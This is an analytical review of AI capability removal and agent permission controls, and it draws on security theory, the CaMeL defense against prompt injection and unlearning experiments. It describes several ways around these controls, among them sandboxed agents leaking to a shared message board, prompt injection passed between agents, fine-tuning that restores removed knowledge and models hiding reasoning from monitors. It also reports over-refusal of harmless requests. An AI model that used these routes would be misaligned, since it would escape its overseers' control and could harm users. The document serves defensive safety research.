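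A few facts from a user can be enough for a model to make a good guess about removed information, without being certain. Bogen and colleagues imagine a model retrained without one person's records. A user types in the person's address and other details, and the model infers something about the person's health from what it learned about similar people. The model can therefore still guess at the contents of records it can no longer repeat.

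### Having someone else do the missing step

A helper can also do the missing step and hand over the result. A model that can't read French can send a letter to a translator and work from the English version. This works even for a model that is bad at learning from its context, because it doesn't have to learn any French, but it will need the translator again for the next letter.

Two systems together can build things that neither can build alone. If one designer has only AND and OR gates and another has only NOT gates, neither can build XOR, but by sharing their gates they can build every Boolean function. In symbols, cl(F ∪ G) can contain things that are in neither cl(F) nor cl(G). So if a developer tests two models separately and finds that neither has a capability, the developer can't conclude that the pair lacks it.

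The model can also help a person fill a gap. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who has nearly everything a task requires and asks the model for the last detail, which is harmless by itself. One person restoring an old clock may need only the number of teeth on a gear, while another has the gears but doesn't understand a line in the repair manual. Because different people lack different pieces, the developer can't identify which one to remove.

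Removal still makes the system depend on the helper, who may be expensive or slow. A human translator can also ask what a letter is for and refuse to continue. If the helper is another model, its developer can add safeguards, though a user will prefer a helper without them.

### The model and its surroundings

Let M be what a model retains after a removal, and S what its surroundings supply, including documents, tools and helpers. By the closure test, a removed capability g is out of reach only if it isn't in

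cl(M ∪ S).

Testing the model alone checks only cl(M). The developer chooses M, but S differs between users and can grow after the model's release. A model that can't answer a question on a hospital computer with no internet connection may answer it easily on a laptop with a browser. The claim "this model can't do g" is therefore incomplete without a description of what the model had access to.

Shumailov and colleagues define knowledge to cover the weights, the context window and anything the model can retrieve. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety research, warns that a model trained without a dangerous capability may acquire it through online search.

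Bogen and colleagues treat unlearning as a problem for whole systems and compare it with older attempts to restrict computers. The computer scientist Ed Felten coined the phrase "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer" for the idea that a machine could run every program except the prohibited ones. A toaster is hard to misuse because it does little besides make toast, but people can make a computer do things its designers never planned, which is why it is useful. The comparison works best for capabilities that consist mostly of reasoning, and removal can achieve more with facts. Bogen and colleagues note that a model may still generate a telephone number that its developer removed, because it has learned what such numbers look like, but it can't link the number to its owner unless someone supplies that information.

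Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter what goes into a model and what comes out, for as long as people use it. A company can do this on its own servers. Bogen and colleagues point out that if the company publishes the weights, whoever runs the model has to add the filters.

A filter that blocks material about tigers has to recognise it, so the developer may have to put the knowledge they removed from the model back into the system, inside the filter. This can still be worthwhile, because a filter can recognise such material without explaining tigers to the user. But whether a passage is harmful can depend on circumstances the filter can't detect, such as what the user already has. A user whose request is blocked also learns that their description came close to a prohibited subject.

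Another option is to train the model to refuse requests about tigers. The developer then has to foresee every prohibited use, and may have to leave the concept of tigers in the model, because a model without that concept would have no basis for refusing when a user describes a tiger.

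## Removing a tool or permission from a software agent

An AI agent acts through software tools, and its developer can list all of them. To stop an agent from sending email, the developer deletes the email tool and can see that it is gone. The closure test therefore suits tools much better than knowledge in a model's weights. But an agent usually shares its computer with other programs and people, and its reach also includes what they do on its behalf.

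### Permission and authority

*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) distinguishes what a program may do directly from what it can bring about. In its example, Alice has *permission* to write to a system file, meaning the system lets her do it directly. Bob doesn't have this permission, but he may send messages to Alice. If Alice writes whatever Bob asks her to, Bob has *authority* to write to the file. Authority covers everything someone can bring about through any chain of permitted acts, including other people's. Bob loses his authority if Alice starts refusing his requests, even though nobody's permissions have changed.

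Miller adapted the distinction from Bishop and Snyder's *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (1979), which examines how information spreads. In one of their examples, a user can't read a colleague's file but can read a copy once the colleague puts it in a shared mailbox. They note that a copy is slightly worse than the original because it may contain mistakes and doesn't change when the file does.

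Suppose a clinic's AI agent may read a patient's record and write to a shared folder, but may not send messages. An outsider may read the folder. The agent can copy the record into the folder, and the outsider can open it there. Two of Bishop and Snyder's rules are enough to derive this:

1. *Post.* If X can read a place where Y can write, X can learn from Y. The outsider can therefore learn from the agent.
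2. *Spy.* If X can learn from Y, and Y can read Z, then X can learn what is in Z. The outsider can therefore learn what is in the record.

An agent without permission to send messages can still show a record to an outsider by copying it into a folder the outsider can read. To prevent this, the developer has to stop the agent from reading the record, stop it from writing to the folder, or stop the outsider from reading the folder. Withholding permission to send messages does prevent the agent from contacting people who have no access to the folder and from telling the outsider to look there.

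Now suppose the outsider can read only a different folder. The record then reaches the outsider only if some program or person moves it there. A nightly backup program that copies the agent's folder into the outsider's would do this, although nobody would think to list it among the agent's tools.

Whether the outsider gets the record depends on what the agent does, which is hard to predict. Miller proposes calculating what could happen if every program and person did everything their permissions allow. The record is safe if it can't reach the outsider even then, and otherwise it may or may not be safe. This method rejects many harmless arrangements, so Miller recommends also considering the known behaviour of some trusted programs. In the clinic, a trusted program placed between the agent and the folder might accept only appointment times.

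In *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Snyder (1980) calculated the smallest number of participants who must act for a right to pass from one place to another. Bishop and Snyder suggested using this number to judge how likely a leak is, since a larger group of accomplices is harder to recruit. The number may be a poor guide for AI agents that run on the same model, because whatever persuades one may persuade the rest.

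### Why no procedure can check every system

Permissions can also change. A platform may let agents create files, start other agents and pass permissions on, and its developer will want to know whether an agent can ever get a permission it shouldn't have. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no procedure can answer this question for every system.

Their model is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might access. Each cell lists permissions. The system also has a fixed list of commands, such as "if Ann owns the file, let Ben read it". A command checks whether certain permissions are in the table and, if they are, can add or delete permissions, or create or destroy rows and columns. A permission *leaks* if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that didn't have it before.

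The proof shows how to build a computer out of permissions. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to fixed rules. The table can imitate any such machine:

1. Each cell of the tape is a row in the table. Each row "owns" the next, which keeps them in order.
2. The symbol in a tape cell is a permission that the row has over itself.
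3. Another permission marks the machine's current position and state.
4. Each of the machine's rules becomes a command. If the machine runs past the end of the tape so far, the command creates another row.

The permission that stands for the machine's final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. No procedure can determine, for every Turing machine, whether this will happen. A procedure that could always predict leaks would be able to determine this, so it can't exist.

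Harrison and colleagues noted that a designer may still be able to prove a particular system safe, though Miller complains that people often misread this result as meaning that nobody can ever determine whether a system leaks. If the commands can't create new rows or columns, there are only finitely many possible tables, and a program could in principle check them all. But a table with ten rows, ten columns and four kinds of permission has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible states.

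They also found a procedure for systems in which each command makes only one change. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* later corrected an error in the proof of how hard this case is. Few real systems are that simple, because even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes.

### A simpler system with a fast test

In the *take–grant model*, designers can't write their own commands. The model has only four:

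- *Take.* If Ann has the take right over Ben, she can copy any of Ben's rights for herself.
- *Grant.* If Ann has the grant right over Ben, she can give him any right that she has.
- *Create.* Ann can create a new program or file and have any rights over it.
- *Remove.* Ann can give up any of her rights.

Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, gave a fast test for whether a right can spread in this model. It works because the direction of a take or grant right turns out not to matter between people who cooperate. Suppose Ann can read a file and has the take right over Ben, while Ben has no rights over Ann. Ben can still get permission to read the file:

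1. Ben creates a box, with take and grant rights over it.
2. Ann takes from Ben the right to grant things to the box.
3. Ann grants the box the right to read the file.
4. Ben takes that right from the box.

A similar trick works if Ann has the grant right over Ben, and Ben has a right that Ann wants. So when everyone involved is an active user or program, one of them can get a right exactly if a chain of take and grant rights links them to someone who has it. A computer can check this by following the links from one end, examining each link at most a fixed number of times, so doubling the number of links roughly doubles the work. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* sets out the extra conditions for chains that pass through files, which can't act by themselves. The test still takes linear time with these conditions.

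If no rights of any kind link two parts of the system, nothing can pass between them, however many steps anyone takes. Miller states this principle as "only connectivity begets connectivity". The separation is an invariant because taking and granting only add links between things already connected through a third, creating something attaches it to its creator, and removing a right never adds a link.

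Users of a take–grant system can create as many files and programs as they like, so unlimited growth doesn't alone make leaks impossible to predict. Leaks become unpredictable in the 1976 model because it combines growth with commands that a designer can write freely. The builder of an AI agent platform therefore has a good reason to give agents a few fixed rules for passing on permissions, even if more flexible rules would be convenient. The builder still needs to run the test, because Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, warn that simple rules can "interact in extremely complex ways".

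A proof about the rules also applies only to systems that follow them. Bishop calls a model "safe" if the forbidden transfer can't happen in it, and a real system "secure" only if its model is safe and the system implements it correctly. Miller's analysis leaves out *covert channels*, ways of communicating that the rules don't define as communication. For instance, one program might signal to another by making the processor busy or idle, without sending a message or writing to a file.

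### Tools that run programs

Removing a specific tool achieves little if the agent keeps a general one. Suppose a developer deletes an agent's email tool but still lets it write and run programs. If the computer has a network connection that any program can use, the agent can write its own program to send email. Even an agent whose only tool runs programs may be able to do anything its account on the computer is allowed to do.

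A program running under an ordinary user account may have far more authority than it needs. *Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, gives the example of Solitaire, which needs only to draw in its window, respond to the player and perhaps save a game. On most systems it runs with all of the player's authority, so it could search their email and sell what it found without breaking any of the system's rules.

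A Unix user can copy a file with either of two commands, "cp" or "cat". The user gives "cp" the names of two files, so it must be able to open any file the user might name. "cat" can do the same job with two files that the system has already opened for it. On today's systems "cat" also runs with all the user's authority, but for this job it needs access only to those two files. A developer could likewise give an agent one open file instead of a tool that opens any file by name.

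A limit on an agent that can run programs holds only if it applies to every program the agent might write. Disconnecting the computer from all networks prevents the agent from sending email with any program, so the developer doesn't have to foresee which ones it will try. Deleting the email tool blocks only one way of sending email, because the agent can still write its own mail program.

However, the agent must actually be disconnected. If another computer regularly copies the agent's folder, information can leave that way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that shared an unsanctioned message board. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), says about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents used it. Each ran in its own *sandbox*, a restricted environment for running programs, so some path must have connected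 the sandboxes.

### Limiting where information can go

Many agents need network access because people use them to answer email or book travel. These agents also read text written by strangers, which exposes them to *prompt injection*, where someone hides instructions in an email or web page and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL, a system meant to prevent this by controlling where information can go.

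Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some meeting notes and email the summary to Sam. CaMeL handles the request like this:

1. A language model that sees the user's request, but not the notes, writes a short program. The program fetches the notes, gets a summary and emails it to Sam.
2. Another piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program. It gives the notes to a second language model, which writes the summary but has no tools.
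3. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. It also keeps track of which values went into making others, so it knows that the summary came from the notes.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a set of rules. If Sam may not read the notes, it can refuse to send him the summary.

If the notes contain a hidden instruction to email someone else, the second model may write a misleading summary, but it can't add another email to the program. If the user had instead asked the agent to email whoever the notes named, anyone who altered the notes could choose the recipient. The labels let the interpreter block that email if the recipient isn't allowed to read the notes.

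With such a system, the clinic could let its agent send messages again. It could label the patient's record as readable only by staff, and have the interpreter refuse to email it to an outsider or put it in a folder outsiders can read. The rules would have to cover both tools. An ordinary sandbox can allow or block email but doesn't check what the email contains. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox allows email, a hijacked agent can send private data in a plausible message.

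*Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises CaMeL's programming language, a cut-down version of Python. The language keeps some Python features, such as errors that can redirect a program, which make it hard to prove strong guarantees about where information goes. The paper recommends a language that lets a computer check the flow of information before the program runs. This is much like choosing take–grant's fixed rules over commands that designers can write freely.

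### The cost in usefulness

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, some with prompt injections. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) summarises results in which CaMeL was much more secure than *tool filtering*, which gives the agent a shorter list of tools, with a comparatively small loss of usefulness. A shorter list can't help if the user's task needs the same tool as the attack. For example, an agent that has to email Sam must keep its email tool, so a hidden instruction can still make it email someone else.

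Measurements of how many tasks an agent can still complete with this kind of protection vary a lot. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that CaMeL originally solved 77% of tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, adapted CaMeL's published code and ran it on the same benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%), while the rival completed 59. The adaptation may account for part of the drop from 77%, so neither figure establishes how many tasks agents can generally complete with this kind of protection.

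Attackers can look for kinds of attack the benchmark doesn't include, so the best reason for confidence is that the design prevents hidden instructions from adding steps to the program.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports that, on a wider set of tasks, CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but kept only 31% of the useful work, nearly all of it on AgentDojo's tasks. CaMeL kept none for three other agents, which worked with software projects, shopping and everyday errands, because it couldn't plan their tasks in full beforehand.

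For example, a user might ask an agent to read a colleague's email and do whatever the colleague asks. The model that writes the program can't see the email, so it doesn't know what steps to include. A rule that stops strangers from giving the agent instructions also stops the colleague. Giving the model more time wouldn't help, because it has to finish the program before the agent opens the email.

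Other designs track information without requiring a complete plan. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, which enforces the limits through a programming language's type system and lets the agent choose each step as it goes. TACIT was about as useful as CaMeL on AgentDojo, and only one attack counted as a success. In that case, a user had asked the agent to book a certain hotel, and someone had planted a recommendation for a different one in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, and the benchmark counted the mention of the other hotel as a successful attack. TACIT had enforced its rules correctly, because they allowed the agent to show public reviews to its user.

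### When agents work together

A group of agents may be insecure even if each agent is secure on its own. Peters-Gill and colleagues studied systems in which one agent delegates work to others and all of them use CaMeL. The first agent treats text from a database as untrusted and keeps it away from the model that writes its program. But if it includes that text in a request to a second agent, the second agent treats the whole request as coming from its user. An instruction hidden in the database can then add a step to the second agent's program, although neither agent has broken its own rules.

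The researchers built a working attack of this kind. On their extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent had its own copy of CaMeL. The low average offers limited reassurance, because an attacker who knows about the gap can target it.

Multi-CaMeL, a proposed defense, separates instructions from untrusted data whenever one agent calls another, and passes the data's labels along with it. This reduced the attack success rate to 0.0%. The agents completed fewer tasks, but the loss tended to be smaller with more capable models and was modest with the strongest.

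## What a removal is worth when it can be worked around

Euclid's five-circle workaround takes so little effort that no geometer would abandon a drawing because of it. A workaround that costs $1 million leaves the capability possible in principle but unaffordable for most people, so removing a capability isn't necessarily pointless just because a model can rebuild it. The value of the removal also depends on who would attempt the workaround and whether anyone could stop them before they finished.

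### The exchange about GRAM

In July 2026, Roland and colleagues published a post about GRAM, which confines a dual-use subject to weights that the developer can delete. A reader asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could learn continually and re-derive any missing knowledge. A contributor replied that the same question applies to data filtering, and argued that both would still help. The contributor considered one case, in which someone feeds an advanced model huge amounts of virology and the model derives instructions for a weapon within its context window. The developer could monitor the context and flag it before the model gave the instructions. Deriving them this way would also take more computing power, because the model would first have to read millions of tokens of virology.

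For a *hosted* model, which runs only on its developer's servers, the better argument for removal is that it helps monitoring. A model that remembers a dangerous procedure can give it in reply to a single sentence, but one that has to derive it must first read a lot of virology, which is much easier to notice. The price of that reading is a weak deterrent, since five million tokens cost only $25 if a million cost $5. Computing power becomes a real obstacle only when the model has to search for something that its reading doesn't contain.

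Siddiqui and colleagues point out that monitoring can also fail, because the classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs make mistakes and a model may conceal its reasoning from a monitor.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run it without any monitor, so the only remaining obstacle is the expense of rebuilding the removed capability. They can also do this by fine-tuning the model, which they pay for only once. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make such fine-tuning more expensive. They trained models on web text after removing the documents that were most strongly medical, which made up 20% of the tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to train on before it could predict such papers as well as a model trained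 on unfiltered text.

A model with about a billion weights needed 100,000 tokens of training to regain the removed capability after filtering alone, and 2.09 million after filtering and gradient ascent. That is about twenty times as many, but still only about 0.01% of the model's original training data. Anyone who can run the model can probably do that much training.

Larger figures in this literature can mislead. Rathi and Radford report a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for token filtering, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering, meaning their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The figure measures how little the model had learned, and an attacker doesn't need 7,000 times as much computing power to teach it. In their fine-tuning attack, the model needed about nine times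 as many tokens after token filtering as after document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi, with a smaller model and different filter settings, found that theirs needed about twice as many.

Finding the right text may be harder than paying for the training. Medical papers are easy to get, but O'Brien and colleagues note that a set of harmless documents and test questions related to biological threats cost more than $200,000 to make. They expect text on the dangerous subject itself to be even harder to assemble, although they don't know how good it would have to be.

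A developer who relies on monitoring also has to consider other developers' models. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card lag the leading models by a year or less. A user stopped by a monitor today may be able to run an equally capable model at home next year, and that model's developer may not have removed any capabilities from it.

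A reader of the GRAM post asked about models that keep learning, but the answer under the post didn't address them. Such a model could derive something once and keep it in its weights. If a derivation costs $10,000 and people use the result 1,000 times, repeating the derivation for every conversation costs $10 million, while doing it once and keeping the result costs $10,000, or $10 per use. After the first time, there is also no long derivation for a monitor to detect. The developer could screen what the model learns before making it permanent, much as training data is filtered, but would have to do so for as long as the model keeps learning.

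### How much time a removal buys

Suppose working around a removal costs $1 million today, all of it for computing. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the cost of the workaround fell at the same rate, it would be about $77,000 after one year, $5,900 after two and $455 after three.

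Their figure may not apply to a detour, because they measured performance on mathematics, science questions and games such as chess, and rebuilding a capability may be a much longer task with no answer key. Even on their benchmarks, the yearly fall ranged from about 7-fold for some games to 19-fold for mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites another study that found a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.23-fold on another. The future cost of the $1 million detour therefore depends heavily on the rate chosen.

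| Yearly fall in cost | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | $310,000 | $96,000 | $30,000 |
| 13-fold | $77,000 | $5,900 | $455 |
| 24.5-fold | $41,000 | $1,700 | $68 |

Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given level of performance falls about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches that level, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. A workaround that has only just become possible might therefore become cheaper especially quickly.

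If costs fall r-fold a year, making a detour k times as expensive postpones the day when a given budget can cover it by

log k / log r years.

If the cost of doing something falls 13-fold a year, a removal that makes it ten times as expensive delays it by about 11 months, and one that makes it a hundred times as expensive delays it by about 22. A ten-year delay would require making it about 138 billion times as expensive. If the cost falls 3.23-fold a year, a tenfold increase delays it by about two years.

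An eleven-month delay can be useful if people prepare during it, for example by fixing software that a model could otherwise help someone attack. Otherwise, it only postpones the harm.

Some expenses don't fall with the price of computing. If $100,000 of the $1 million pays for laboratory work at a constant price, the detour still costs about $100,400 after three years at the 13-fold rate. More computing also can't derive a fact that nothing else implies.

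But one person's spending can end the delay for everyone. If the result is a written procedure or a set of fine-tuned weights, the first person to pay for it can publish it, and others can just download it. The budget that matters is then the budget of the richest person who wants the result and is willing to share it.

### Two different threats

Removal works best against someone who lacks knowledge and wants a model to supply it. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and their filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. When they answered in their own words, the models sometimes wrote fluent nonsense, such as the claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. A doctor would notice the mistake, but someone who needs the model to teach them medicine might not. An expert could correct the model or give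 it the missing facts, but needs its help less.

A model that can derive the missing knowledge itself poses a different threat, because a user may have to supply only the goal. The model can look for a route, test its attempts and correct its mistakes. Small models have already reinvented some of the algorithms that researchers removed from them. An agent might also rebuild a removed method without a malicious user, if the method would help it finish an ordinary task. Removal makes the work longer and more expensive and gives a monitor more to inspect, but it doesn't stop a model that can work out what is missing.

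Removal protects against uninformed users because they can't fill the gap themselves, so a model that fills it for them takes that protection away. A removal can therefore stop working against beginners once they have access to a better model, even if no one tampers with the one the developer released.

### Whether alignment would be enough

How a developer trains a model to behave partly determines whether the model rebuilds a capability when it can. This raises the question of whether developers should work only on *alignment*, that is, making models act according to people's intentions and values.

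Siddiqui and colleagues argue in their position paper that capability control should be a separate goal from alignment. What counts as aligned behaviour depends on context, and attackers exploit this, for instance by presenting a harmful request as educational. Capability control would set limits that apply in every context. For example, a model should not give detailed guidance on making a pathogen deadlier, whoever asks and whatever their reason. Developers who treat such limits as part of alignment may focus on training, though they could also control the data and the software around the model.

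They also suspect that most of the performance models lose in safety training comes from capability control, not alignment. Their evidence is that models often refuse harmless requests, which looks more like an effect of restrictions than of learning to follow instructions. They ran no experiment to separate the two effects.

The most serious objection they consider is that a perfectly aligned model would need no such limits, because it would never misuse its capabilities. They reply that alignment will always leave room for manipulation, so developers also need a hard limit on what the model can do. But removing a capability limits a model less when the model is better at rebuilding it from what remains. For hosted models, the hard limit then has to come mainly from controls around the model.

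The objection is much weaker for models whose weights are published. Anyone who downloads such a model can train it to behave differently, however well its developer aligned it. If the developer has removed its knowledge of a subject, they at least have to teach it that subject too.

Siddiqui and colleagues define capability control by absolute limits, but they answer critics who call removal futile by arguing that it makes attacks require more resources. The evidence supports only this more modest aim. That is enough to justify using removal alongside other safeguards, but not to promise that a model will never regain a removed capability.

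### What legitimate users lose

The contributor who defended GRAM called removing virology "better or equal" to leaving it in. That is true with respect to attackers, who gain nothing from the removal, but the contributor left out everyone else who wanted to use the knowledge, such as vaccine researchers.

Performance on neighbouring subjects falls too, as it does when a developer cuts the facts that support a target. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much less probability their billion-weight models gave to the correct answers to test questions than an unfiltered model did. They applied RMU, the unlearning method, to a model they had already filtered. Higher numbers in the table mean a larger drop.

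| Method | Medicine | Biology | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 |
| DETER | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

Every method damaged biology, which nobody wanted to remove, but the amount of damage varied a good deal. DETER did less damage to biology than token filtering did, even though it damaged medicine more. A better method can therefore reduce the loss to legitimate users, even if it can't eliminate it.

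Legitimate users can use the workaround too, but they pay for it each time. If a removal adds $50 to the cost of each answer, 10,000 researchers who each need 100 answers a year pay an extra $50 million a year, while an attacker who needs one answer pays an extra $50. A removal that is cheap to work around can therefore burden honest users more than the people it targets. Giving trusted users a version with the knowledge left in, as GRAM allows, avoids this, but someone then has to decide whom to trust and keep that version secure.

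A developer may also want the model to decline questions about the missing subject instead of inventing answers. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of other questions. They suggest that it had learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. After document filtering, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The filtered models were also worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would struggle to make one refuse questions about infectious disease and try to answer those about neurology.

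### Mistaking poor recall for lack of reach

The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained did poorly when working from memory but well when given a summary of the relevant paper. A developer who saw only the scores from memory might wrongly conclude that the models couldn't help anyone with the subject.

Removing a capability can leave people less safe than removing nothing if the developer then drops another safeguard. Suppose that half of all attempts to misuse a model succeed when it has no safeguards. Removal reduces this to 10%, and a monitor stops nine out of ten attempts that would otherwise succeed. If the two work independently, the monitor alone leaves a 5% success rate, and both together leave 1%. A developer who sees the model fail a recall test, decides that the danger is gone and switches off the monitor is left with 10%, twice the rate with the monitor alone.

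Fine-tuning tests can also be too reassuring. Roland and colleagues allowed about half a million tokens for each subject in their main experiments. They describe this as a model of a limited adversary, so the results don't cover a better-equipped one. Siddiqui and colleagues consider it an open problem to certify that a model lacks a capability rather than just hasn't shown it.

To test what a model can still do after a removal, testers would give it what a determined user could, including plenty of time, a search tool, a way to run code, relevant documents and hints. If the model's weights are published, testers would also fine-tune it. They would run the unmodified model under the same conditions and see how far a person gets with the search tool alone. If that person does as well without the model, the model adds little to the danger.

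Tests of a removal should report how much it costs to get a success from the model before and after. Suppose each attempt by the unmodified model costs $5 and succeeds 80% of the time, so a success costs about $6 on average. After the removal, each attempt takes longer and costs $50, and only 2% succeed, so a success costs $2,500, or 400 times as much. If costs fall 13-fold a year, a success will cost about $6 again after about 28 months. This estimate assumes that the user can recognise a success and that no better model appears with the knowledge intact. A score of zero on a recall test gives no basis for such an estimate. If the model never succeeds, the testers can report how much they spent trying, and they should try again when stronger models or cheaper computing become available.

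Testers can't safely do all of this with a dangerous subject, because a successful run would produce what the developer wanted to prevent. Medicine is a useful substitute, but a model can read about it in millions of public documents. The estimate may understate the value of removal for a subject whose key facts are unpublished, and overstate it for one that a model can work out mostly by reasoning and testing its own code.
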